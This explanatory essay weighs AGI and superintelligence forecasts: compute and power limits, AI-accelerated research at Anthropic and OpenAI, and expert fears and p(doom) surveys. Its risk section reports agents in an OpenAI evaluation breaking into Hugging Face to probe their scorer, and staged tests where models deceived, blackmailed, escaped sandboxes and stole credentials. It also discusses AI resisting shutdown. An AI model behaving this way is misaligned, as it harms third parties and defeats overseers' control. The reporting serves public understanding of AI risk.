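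Both findings can be true if agents are getting better at long tasks while still failing at some short ones for reasons mostly unrelated to length. OpenAI's breakdown suggests this, since its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. A single horizon averages over these differences, but an employer that wants to replace a worker also needs the agent to do the tasks it is weak at.

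### Can the inputs keep growing?

If the price of compute falls by 30% a year, as Todd says it historically has, using three to four times as much each year means spending 2.1 to 2.8 times as much money. At that rate, a training run that cost $1 billion would be followed four years later by one that cost about $20–60 billion. The 77% rise in the four large companies' capital spending is already below the 110–180% a year this would require, although they can devote a growing share of the total to AI. According to the online essay, continuing this growth after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. Prices have also stopped falling. Todd found that the cost of renting chips rose by about 30% in the four months before he wrote.

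Electricity is another limit. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking puts the largest operational AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Companies can order more chips far faster than utilities can build the power stations and transmission lines needed to run them.

AGI may arrive during the current expansion, but if it doesn't, these limits could slow progress for many years while researchers look for smaller gains in efficiency. The online essay also predicts that the recent gains from reinforcement learning will fade once this training uses a large share of companies' compute, because companies can then no longer multiply it cheaply. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November finding that some abilities were still growing exponentially is evidence against a slowdown in 2026, but not against one in 2027.

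The usual reply is that the limits may come too late to matter. After two years of fast growth, horizons were already about ten times longer than the older trend would have made them, and better algorithms could make up for some of the missing compute. AI that speeds up AI research, the subject of the next section, could supply those algorithms.

### Are language models the wrong design?

Yann LeCun accepts that language models are useful but denies that improving them will lead to human-level intelligence. In September 2026 he still called them "not a viable path" to it, according to the French publication Alliancy. He argues that text contains only a small part of what people know about the world. A young child learns by watching that objects fall and that a cup holds water, long before reading about either. LeCun wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict in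 abstract terms what will happen next, and that use these predictions to plan. He calls the predictive part a world model.

He has also argued that errors compound as a model writes one fragment at a time, so long answers tend to go wrong. The growth in time horizons is a serious problem for this argument. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of that growth to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. An agent that notices an error and goes back can still reach a correct answer. The Riemann proof is a more extreme example, although Lean could reject faulty steps there, and most work has no such check.

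LeCun's point about the physical world is harder to answer with the evidence so far, because neither software tasks nor proofs test it. His critics can reply that AGI, as the term is commonly used, only requires work at a computer. They can also point out that the trend continued while developers repeatedly changed their methods, most recently by adding large-scale reinforcement learning, so extending the trend doesn't assume that today's design is final. But if AGI requires a new idea as big as LeCun thinks, the past rate of improvement is little help in predicting when somebody will have it.

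### Ability and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think even very capable AI will change the economy only over decades, because firms have to turn models into dependable products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. They compare this to electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned the factory around electric power, which took decades.

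Available data give this view considerable support. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. People evidently have yet to review, combine or find a use for much of the extra code.

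Workers' own impressions are a poor guide to these gains. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025. Current tools are much better and may no longer slow developers down, but developers probably still overestimate the benefit.

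Fast revenue growth is the best evidence on the other side, since customers are unlikely to keep increasing their spending eightfold a year on tools that don't help them. But revenue only measures what firms pay, and McKinsey's figures suggest that many have yet to see a return.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against forecasts of sudden mass unemployment or explosive economic growth. It is weaker against the claim that AGI will exist soon, because the companies that build AI also adopt it fastest. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. If progress toward AGI depends mainly on work inside a few such companies, slow adoption in hospitals and law firms will do little to delay it.

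## Could AI that does AI research bring superintelligence within a year or two?

Frontier labs now use their models to help build the next ones, which could then speed up the research behind their own successors. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and the idea is the modern form of Good's argument about ultraintelligent machines. But help from AI doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, because research tends to get harder as a field matures. Progress will accelerate only if the help grows faster than the difficulty.

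### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

A short equation captures the condition. Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning how much ability a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing power, and let R be research effort. The yearly percentage growth of A is then

growth of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the pace by only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast progress gets harder. If β is 1, the same effort produces half as much growth once the software is twice as good.

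As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as labs can hire. If AI does all of it, software that is twice as good lets a company run about twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A makes A's percentage growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises only if λ is greater than β. It stays constant if the two are equal and falls as the software improves if β is greater.

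If the first doubling of software quality takes 12 months, λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the next three doublings take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take a little over three years, and the last takes about two weeks. If β is 1.5 instead, the next three doublings take 17, 24 and 34 months, and all ten take 75 years. AI does all the research in both cases, so full automation of AI research is not enough to produce an intelligence explosion.

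Real research has more than one feedback loop, because better AI can write code, generate training data and earn money for more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models several such loops and shows that acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. In the equation above, 1% better software brings 1% more effort, which sustains the same growth rate at a software level λ/β% higher. The product of the elasticities is therefore λ/β, and growth accelerates only if this exceeds 1.

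In mid-September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put existing data into their model. Their rough calculation suggested that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by themselves, though they seemed to be getting stronger. Much better data on one company appeared seven weeks later.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look so far at how much AI is speeding up a frontier lab. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

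The main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make about two years of past progress in one year. Given the other evidence as well, METR judges that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

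The estimate depends on how METR does the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the drop. The figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the first explanation is right, part of the acceleration is an artefact.

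The evidence also depends heavily on unreleased models. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there had been one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out, but nobody outside the company can test them.

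METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. This guess deserves less weight than the 1.9 figure, which can be calculated from benchmark scores. Estimating AI's share requires knowing how fast Anthropic would have moved without its models, which no lab has tested.

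The interviews suggest that AI helps mostly as an assistant. It cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

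METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which a reader would want for estimating λ and β. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

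His reason is plausible, but Anthropic's earlier public account was also more reassuring than its private one. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible, though it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

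### How a doubled pace became a 2027 forecast

If the pace of AI research doubles once and then stays there, progress that would have taken ten years takes five. A forecaster who expects superintelligence within a year or two has to expect an explosion, in which the pace keeps rising, or think that AI is already close.

Lifland and colleagues combined METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled with its guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. They concluded that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. The benchmark result gives the same figure, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. But the same calculation gives only 1.3 if it starts from METR's 1.4-fold speedup for all developers. If AI caused half of Anthropic's acceleration, the figure would be 1.45.

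They also stress that a 1.7-fold pace is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Under the equation, if λ is 0.5, effort has to rise almost threefold to make software progress 1.7 times as fast. Some progress also comes from buying more chips, which AI researchers don't directly accelerate. If chips account for half of progress and that half doesn't speed up, software progress has to be 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, and effort has to rise nearly sixfold.

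Such a speed-up was about five months ahead of the group's own *AI 2027* scenario, and it surprised them. Less than three months earlier, their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. Those settings gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029, so in most simulated futures the big gains from automation came later. Lifland and colleagues have since looked for the mistake in both the model's parameters and its structure, without reaching a firm conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The 1.3 times implied by the all-developer figure would fit Greenblatt's forecast.

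The group then estimated the arrival of an SAR in several ways.

| Method | What it assumes | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of progress continues without speeding up further | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports | The help that employees report from AI keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The shift of Anthropic's research tasks toward AI continues | Late 2027 |
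| Help per index point | Each point on Epoch's index adds more help than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Software progress alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures model | AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Research taste is the ability to pick experiments that are likely to produce useful results. The first row is the most persuasive because it only requires the current pace to continue. But it also requires a good estimate of how close models are now to the best human researchers, which is hard to obtain.

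The other rows provide less independent support than their number suggests. One version of the fourth row uses the same kind of staff reports as the second, and METR has repeatedly warned against relying on such reports. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The third row extrapolates from Anthropic's own figures. In September the company said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, and noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings. Benjamin Todd, extrapolating from the same data, projects that Claude will lead internal research by mid-2027. Claude's share may well keep rising quickly, but the remaining tasks are probably harder to hand over.

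The last row has a different weakness. Lifland and colleagues kept their old model and discarded the simulated runs that did not match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The model had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance, so either the model or the measurement may be wrong, but discarding runs treats the measurement as correct. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in a typical run that matched only the November figure.

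### OpenAI's smaller increase

OpenAI's research-acceleration update, published on 18 November, reports growth in agent use that looks at least as dramatic as Anthropic's. For each researcher, OpenAI's agents did about half a working day of work per day in May and 5.7 working days by October, counting eight hours of continuous running as one working day. More than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once.

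The results of all this activity are less impressive. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. That is about 1.17 times the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the trend since late 2024, a ratio far below METR's 1.9.

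The two ratios are not quite comparable. Epoch's baseline overlaps with the period that OpenAI measured, so any acceleration since August 2025 raises both numbers and shrinks the ratio. An average over more than a year can also hide a change in its last few months, and most of the rise in agent use came after May. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement-learning work in the summer after its agents attacked Hugging Face. That pause may have slowed its models' progress. Even a small rise on the index can matter. Naam cites a rule of thumb that a five-point rise doubles a model's time horizon at 80% success. At 14 points a year, the horizon would grow about sevenfold in a year, and at 16.4, almost tenfold. But he doubts that such horizons reflect real work.

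Still, the lower number makes it harder to apply METR's result to the whole industry. Both labs have powerful internal agents and use them heavily. If AI were already doubling the pace of research wherever labs used it, OpenAI's index should probably have risen faster than it did. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to the company catching up. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation fairly well.

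He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. This need not contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute, since a lab can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

New training methods are another possible cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That shows progress can speed up because people had a good idea, without a loop in which AI speeds up AI research. New training methods explain METR's measurements less well, since reasoning models had already come out during METR's baseline period.

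In a survey of 101 OpenAI staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute to keep frontier coding agents for three months. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that 60 people with agents do as much work as 100 without them, so agents multiply labour by about 1.7. With λ at 0.5, that would make software progress about 1.3 times as fast. People are bad at answering hypothetical questions like this, and a team might shed its least useful 40% first. But the result is far below the 12-fold gains in Anthropic's Slack polls and closer to what one would expect from both companies' benchmark trends.

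### What could slow the loop

One possible reason the pace has only doubled, despite a 12-fold gain for employees, is that AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose 45% of the time needed to improve a model goes to work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole process then becomes only 1.7 times as fast. Even if the fast part took no time, the process would be only 1.8 times as fast. OpenAI made the same point in its September post, writing that the least automatable tasks will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

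The bottleneck sceptics mention most is compute for experiments. A new training method may work on a small model and fail on a large one, so researchers have to test it at scale, and a thousand AI researchers still have to share the same chips. Suppose doubling their number on a fixed stock of chips raises effective research effort by only 32%. R then grows as A^0.4 rather than in proportion to A, and the condition for acceleration becomes 0.4 × λ > β. The accelerating example above, with λ at 1 and β at 0.5, no longer meets this condition, and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before. Ege Erdil doubts an explosion on a fixed supply of chips for roughly this reason.

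There are good replies to the concern that experiments will slow progress. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and a researcher with better judgment about which experiments to run needs fewer of them. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would block further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that there are no clear bottlenecks. METR is more cautious, saying that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in and that it is not confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis.

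Research judgement currently looks like the firmest limit. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that the researchers who worked on pre-training for GPT-6 Astra credited people with every core idea and the models with helping to carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of its report, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

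TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents struggle to plan experiments and often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes. The human advantage may not last, however. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that it would last long, and two months passed between a model built entirely on human ideas and one that Codex had helped conceive. But Codex contributed only a small share of the second model's ideas, and the evidence consists of a few people's recollections.

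Data could also become scarce, especially for tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. AI could in principle build training environments for practicing such tasks, but at OpenAI, agents succeeded at only 29% of the tasks that involved creating environments for training and evaluation.

The loop might also improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as doing well on AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones that most valuable work requires. Each generation of AI could be much better at building models that pass automatic tests, while its judgement about people and institutions improves slowly. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far it carries over to others. A superintelligence, as forecasters use the term, would have to be far better than people at both narrow and broad capabilities.

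### Measurements that would settle it

The autumn's data could mean that AI has begun to drive a self-reinforcing acceleration in AI progress. It could also mean that Anthropic caught up with its rivals and spent more, with useful but limited help from AI. If AI is driving a self-reinforcing acceleration, Anthropic's index scores should climb faster with each new model in 2027, even if its spending grows no faster than before. If catching up and higher spending explain the gains, its rate of improvement should fall back toward that of other labs once it has no gap left to close. To tell which explanation is right, the labs would have to score their unreleased models on the same tests and compare them with the same baseline period. They would also need harder tests, because models already score close to full marks on many of Anthropic's benchmarks.

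Outsiders cannot estimate λ or β from scores alone. They also need to know how much compute a lab needs each quarter to reach a fixed level of ability, and how much human effort, agent effort and experiment compute went into lowering that amount. OpenAI's elevenfold rise in agent work would be a useful natural experiment if the company also published its efficiency gains. Cunningham and colleagues list quantities that AI companies could measure and share fairly easily. METR saw some of the relevant figures at Anthropic, so the obstacle there is secrecy rather than a lack of records.

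A trial could measure how much of the progress is due to AI. A lab could give some research teams its current agents and others a model from a year earlier, with equal compute, and compare how much each team improves training efficiency over three months. OpenAI asked researchers in a survey to imagine almost exactly this comparison. Running the trial would slow a frontier lab down, so it is unlikely to happen while competitors are close behind, but even a small trial would provide better evidence than a Slack poll.

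METR (2026) has proposed a cheaper test, the expenditure horizon. It uses problems whose solutions people have already worked hard to optimise, and measures how much agents improve on the best solutions as spending rises, including the cost of experiments. An agent that beats a heavily optimised human solution has done something close to real research, and the cost shows whether a lab would gain by using it. In an August 2026 note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for AI's effect in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms.

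The earliest sign that research judgement is no longer a bottleneck may be that AI agents are proposing the core ideas behind new models. OpenAI could check for this by repeating its interviews for every major model. It could also ask researchers to record who proposed each core idea before they know whether it worked, since people tend to remember contributing more than they did. If agents supply most of the ideas behind a model in 2027, and those ideas work at full scale, the strongest reason to expect the loop to stall will no longer hold.

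## What do these researchers fear?

Many people who expect AI to start improving itself fear what would follow. Some worry that an AI might stop doing what its makers want, and others that it might obey a terrorist or dictator. Better alignment would help with the first problem, but it could worsen the second by making AI more useful to such people.

### Losing control

Developers train AI by rewarding results that a computer can measure, and those are never exactly the results they want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the problem as getting "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", a line Grace and colleagues quoted to the AI researchers they surveyed. Nobody can read a network's billions of numbers and tell what it has learned to pursue. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that engineers grow these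 systems rather than design them and so cannot inspect their plans, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In the 2023 survey, 61% of respondents thought it unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI's choices.

Slightly wrong goals need not be dangerous if people can correct them, but these researchers fear that a capable system would have a reason to prevent the correction. Whatever it is trying to achieve, it will probably do better if nobody switches it off and if it has more money, computers and influence. Researchers call this tendency for different goals to lead to the same intermediate aims instrumental convergence. People might be unable to stop such a system if it were far more capable than they are. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop deep learning, told the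 BBC that it could cause chaos just by talking to people, and could also design biological viruses or carry out devastating cyberattacks.

Anthropic has seen some of this behaviour in staged tests, where its models have deceived people and, in simulated settings, blackmailed them. The Financial Express article *‘AI could kill all humans’* describes a model trained in an environment where it could exploit weaknesses in its reward system. In later tests, it broke out of a simulated sandbox, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure while trying to finish its assigned task. Such tests can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

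Sceptics mostly doubt that wrong goals would lead to a bid for power. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that some AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, and "take actions to attain power" was the only one that the median respondent gave less than an even chance. Another objection is that people could turn a misbehaving system off, though they would have to know that they needed to. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 35% thought turning such a system off would always be possible, although 51% expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

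### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation of its agents in an environment it believed was isolated. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in the evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. OpenAI's researchers had not known about it while they were running the test, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr.

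In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorized, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

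The incident fits the first part of the argument about losing control well, since the agents were trying to raise their score in a way nobody had intended. It is weaker evidence that AI would try to take over, because the agents were already taking a hacking test, their apparent aim was narrow, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew. However, OpenAI took at least a week to discover the attack, which is a problem for anyone relying on the off switch.

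It also alarmed people inside the labs. Nine people told The New York Times that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gathered afterwards to discuss what to do (the article is reprinted in The Straits Times as *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, said incidents like this one had made him more worried that models were developing faster than companies could control them.

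### AI that obeys the wrong people

Few people have both the desire to release a deadly virus and the knowledge to make one. An AI that gives expert help to anybody would make that combination more common, although written advice doesn't supply materials or laboratory skill. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Anthropic and Google have disclosed attempts to use their models to develop biological weapons. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first. Defence against a new virus would be harder, because vaccinating a population takes much longer than sending out a software update.

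Others fear that a government or a handful of people will use AI to seize power. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order or go on strike. If AI could do all those jobs, whoever controlled the best system would need far fewer people to cooperate. In November 2026, Paul Christiano said there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones, which quotes him, calls the idea of an overthrow that soon an outlier view even among people who worry about AI. Using AI to stage a coup would probably require a large lead over everyone else, and several companies have models of similar strength. But an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one.

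Published researchers worry about these human dangers more often than about AI with its own aims. According to Portfolio, between 69% and 72% of respondents in the AI Impacts survey from December 2024 thought that dangerous groups with powerful tools, authoritarian control and growing inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figures for two scenarios about powerful AI with badly set goals were 46% and 43%. The question didn't separate how likely respondents thought a scenario was from how bad they thought it would be, so someone might have given a low rating to a disaster they considered terrible but unlikely.

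### Mass unemployment

When machines took over one kind of work in the past, people moved to work that machines couldn't do. AGI would leave much less of that work. Wages could then fall even while the economy grew, and most people would depend on whoever owned the machines. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 47% of respondents thought this kind of economic powerlessness deserved substantial or extreme concern. A government could tax the owners and share out the proceeds, which makes unemployment look like the most manageable of these dangers. But a government that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes has less reason to look after them, so the problem becomes much worse if power is already concentrated.

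Some critics think all of this distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Landymore reports in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating* that the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci told a NeurIPS conference she kept hearing about "mass unemployment versus human extinction" and little about problems such as chatbot addiction. That may be true of conference talk, but it doesn't reflect what most researchers worry about. False information such as deepfakes, which is already a problem, topped the list of concerns in both AI Impacts surveys, at 86% and then 83%.

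### Having helped to cause it

People who build AI also fear that they will share the blame. Hinton said in 2023, after leaving Google, that he regretted his life's work. After three years training models for OpenAI and Anthropic, Coxon accused them of "gambling with our lives."

If a researcher's work raised the chance of human extinction by only one in a million, the expected toll would be about 8,000 deaths, since roughly eight billion people are alive. When the possible harm is so large, it helps less than one might expect to think that somebody else would have done the same work. By the same calculation, lowering the risk by one in a million would save an expected 8,000 lives. A researcher who helps make models both safer and more capable may have no reliable way to tell whether she is raising or lowering the risk.

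### Why an early date makes the fear worse

In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. That reason no longer applies to anyone who has since come to expect AGI within a few years. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that Christiano warned in September 2026 of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

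The date matters because safety methods may not be ready. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, considers the risk from today's models low. But he says that researchers do not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and are not clearly on track to find one. If we assume that ready methods would prevent a catastrophe, the risk is

risk = P(methods not ready when superintelligence arrives) × P(catastrophe if they are not ready)

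Suppose the second probability is 40%, and the chance that the methods are ready is 20% in 2028 and 60% in 2038. The risk is then 32% if superintelligence arrives in 2028 and 16% if it arrives in 2038. These numbers are invented, but anyone who thinks readiness improves with time will also find that the risk is lower if superintelligence arrives later.

That conclusion depends on safety research making real progress over the extra years, and on companies using the results even when they are expensive. It also depends on the wait not creating new dangers, for example by giving many more companies and governments enough chips to build their own superintelligence. Progress seems the safest of these assumptions, since researchers have had little time to study highly capable models. It is much less certain that companies in a race would adopt expensive safety methods.

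One reply is that work done late may be worth far more than work done early. A theorist twenty years ago had to guess what advanced AI would look like. Anthropic couldn't study a model that exploits its own reward system until it had a model capable of doing so. The last year before superintelligence may also bring more money, more staff and much better AI assistants than all the years before it, in which case readiness would depend mainly on how well people used that year. In the 2023 survey, more than half of respondents called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. That is consistent with the case for waiting, but the survey didn't ask for their reasons, and some may have thought the problem too hard to make progress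 on.

The reply is strongest if AI spends a long time capable enough for researchers to learn from but too weak to cause a disaster. An intelligence explosion would shorten that period. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, expects that AI that had been through such a feedback loop could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". The speed of the last few steps may therefore matter more than their date. Gradual progress ending in 2029 could give researchers more useful time than a sudden jump in 2035.

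### What surveys find about extinction

Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The two figures differ so much because a minority gave very high answers. For example, if 85 people out of 100 say 5% and the other 15 say 80%, the median is 5% and the mean is about 16%, even though nobody answered 16%.

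Small changes in wording also changed the answers. Other respondents estimated the probability that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all the ways together. Perhaps the mention of control brought a concrete story to mind.

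In the December 2024 survey, the median answer to the general question was 10%, up from 5% the year before. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a median can jump that far when only a few answers change. In 2023, 47% of those who answered the general question gave at least 10%, compared with 51% across all versions of the question in the later survey. The mean rose only to 18.3%.

The choice of respondents matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to the audience of a Harvard event on AI risk before it began, and the mean answer was 50.5%. People who go to such an event are probably more worried than most. Answers were much lower in a 2022 study, cited by Grace and colleagues, that asked about extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

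### What one person's number means

Researchers use "p(doom)" to mean the probability a person gives to AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists expert estimates ranging from 0% to almost 100% and calls them guesstimates.

Estimates of the risk differ in the event they describe, the period they cover and the conditions they assume. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a 70% chance of human extinction within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026). The table compares some of the best-known estimates.

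| Who | Event | Estimate | Time limit and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, in *The Economics of p(doom)* | Existential catastrophe | 0% | None stated |
| Superforecasters, in Grace and colleagues | Extinction | Median 0.38% | By 2100 |
| Over 270 AI experts, in NDTV | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 10% | Within five years, without more safeguards |
| Geoffrey Hinton, in International Business Times | AI kills all humans | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | Within a decade |
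| Evan Hubinger, in The Straits Times | AI kills all humans | "Greater than 10 per cent" | Within a decade |
| Elon Musk, in Ghaffary | AI destroys humanity | Up to 20% | None stated |
| Dario Amodei, in Ghaffary | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | None stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, in Klainerman | Extinction | About 50% | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, in Klainerman | Extinction | 70% | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
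| Roman Yampolskiy, in Field | Existential catastrophe | 99% | None stated |

Three of the rows contain 10%, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because a single expensive cyberattack that killed nobody could count as the event in the NDTV row. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists Hinton's estimate as about 50%. His lower figure in the table doesn't necessarily mean he has become less worried, because the 50% estimate may not have been limited to a decade.

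These numbers are almost impossible to check. Someone who gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance gives survival 90%, and someone who says 1% gives it 99%, so humanity's survival would favour the more optimistic estimate by a factor of only 1.1. If humanity died out, no one would be left to check. A weather forecaster's 10% has a more definite meaning, because we can count how often it rained on the days she gave that forecast.

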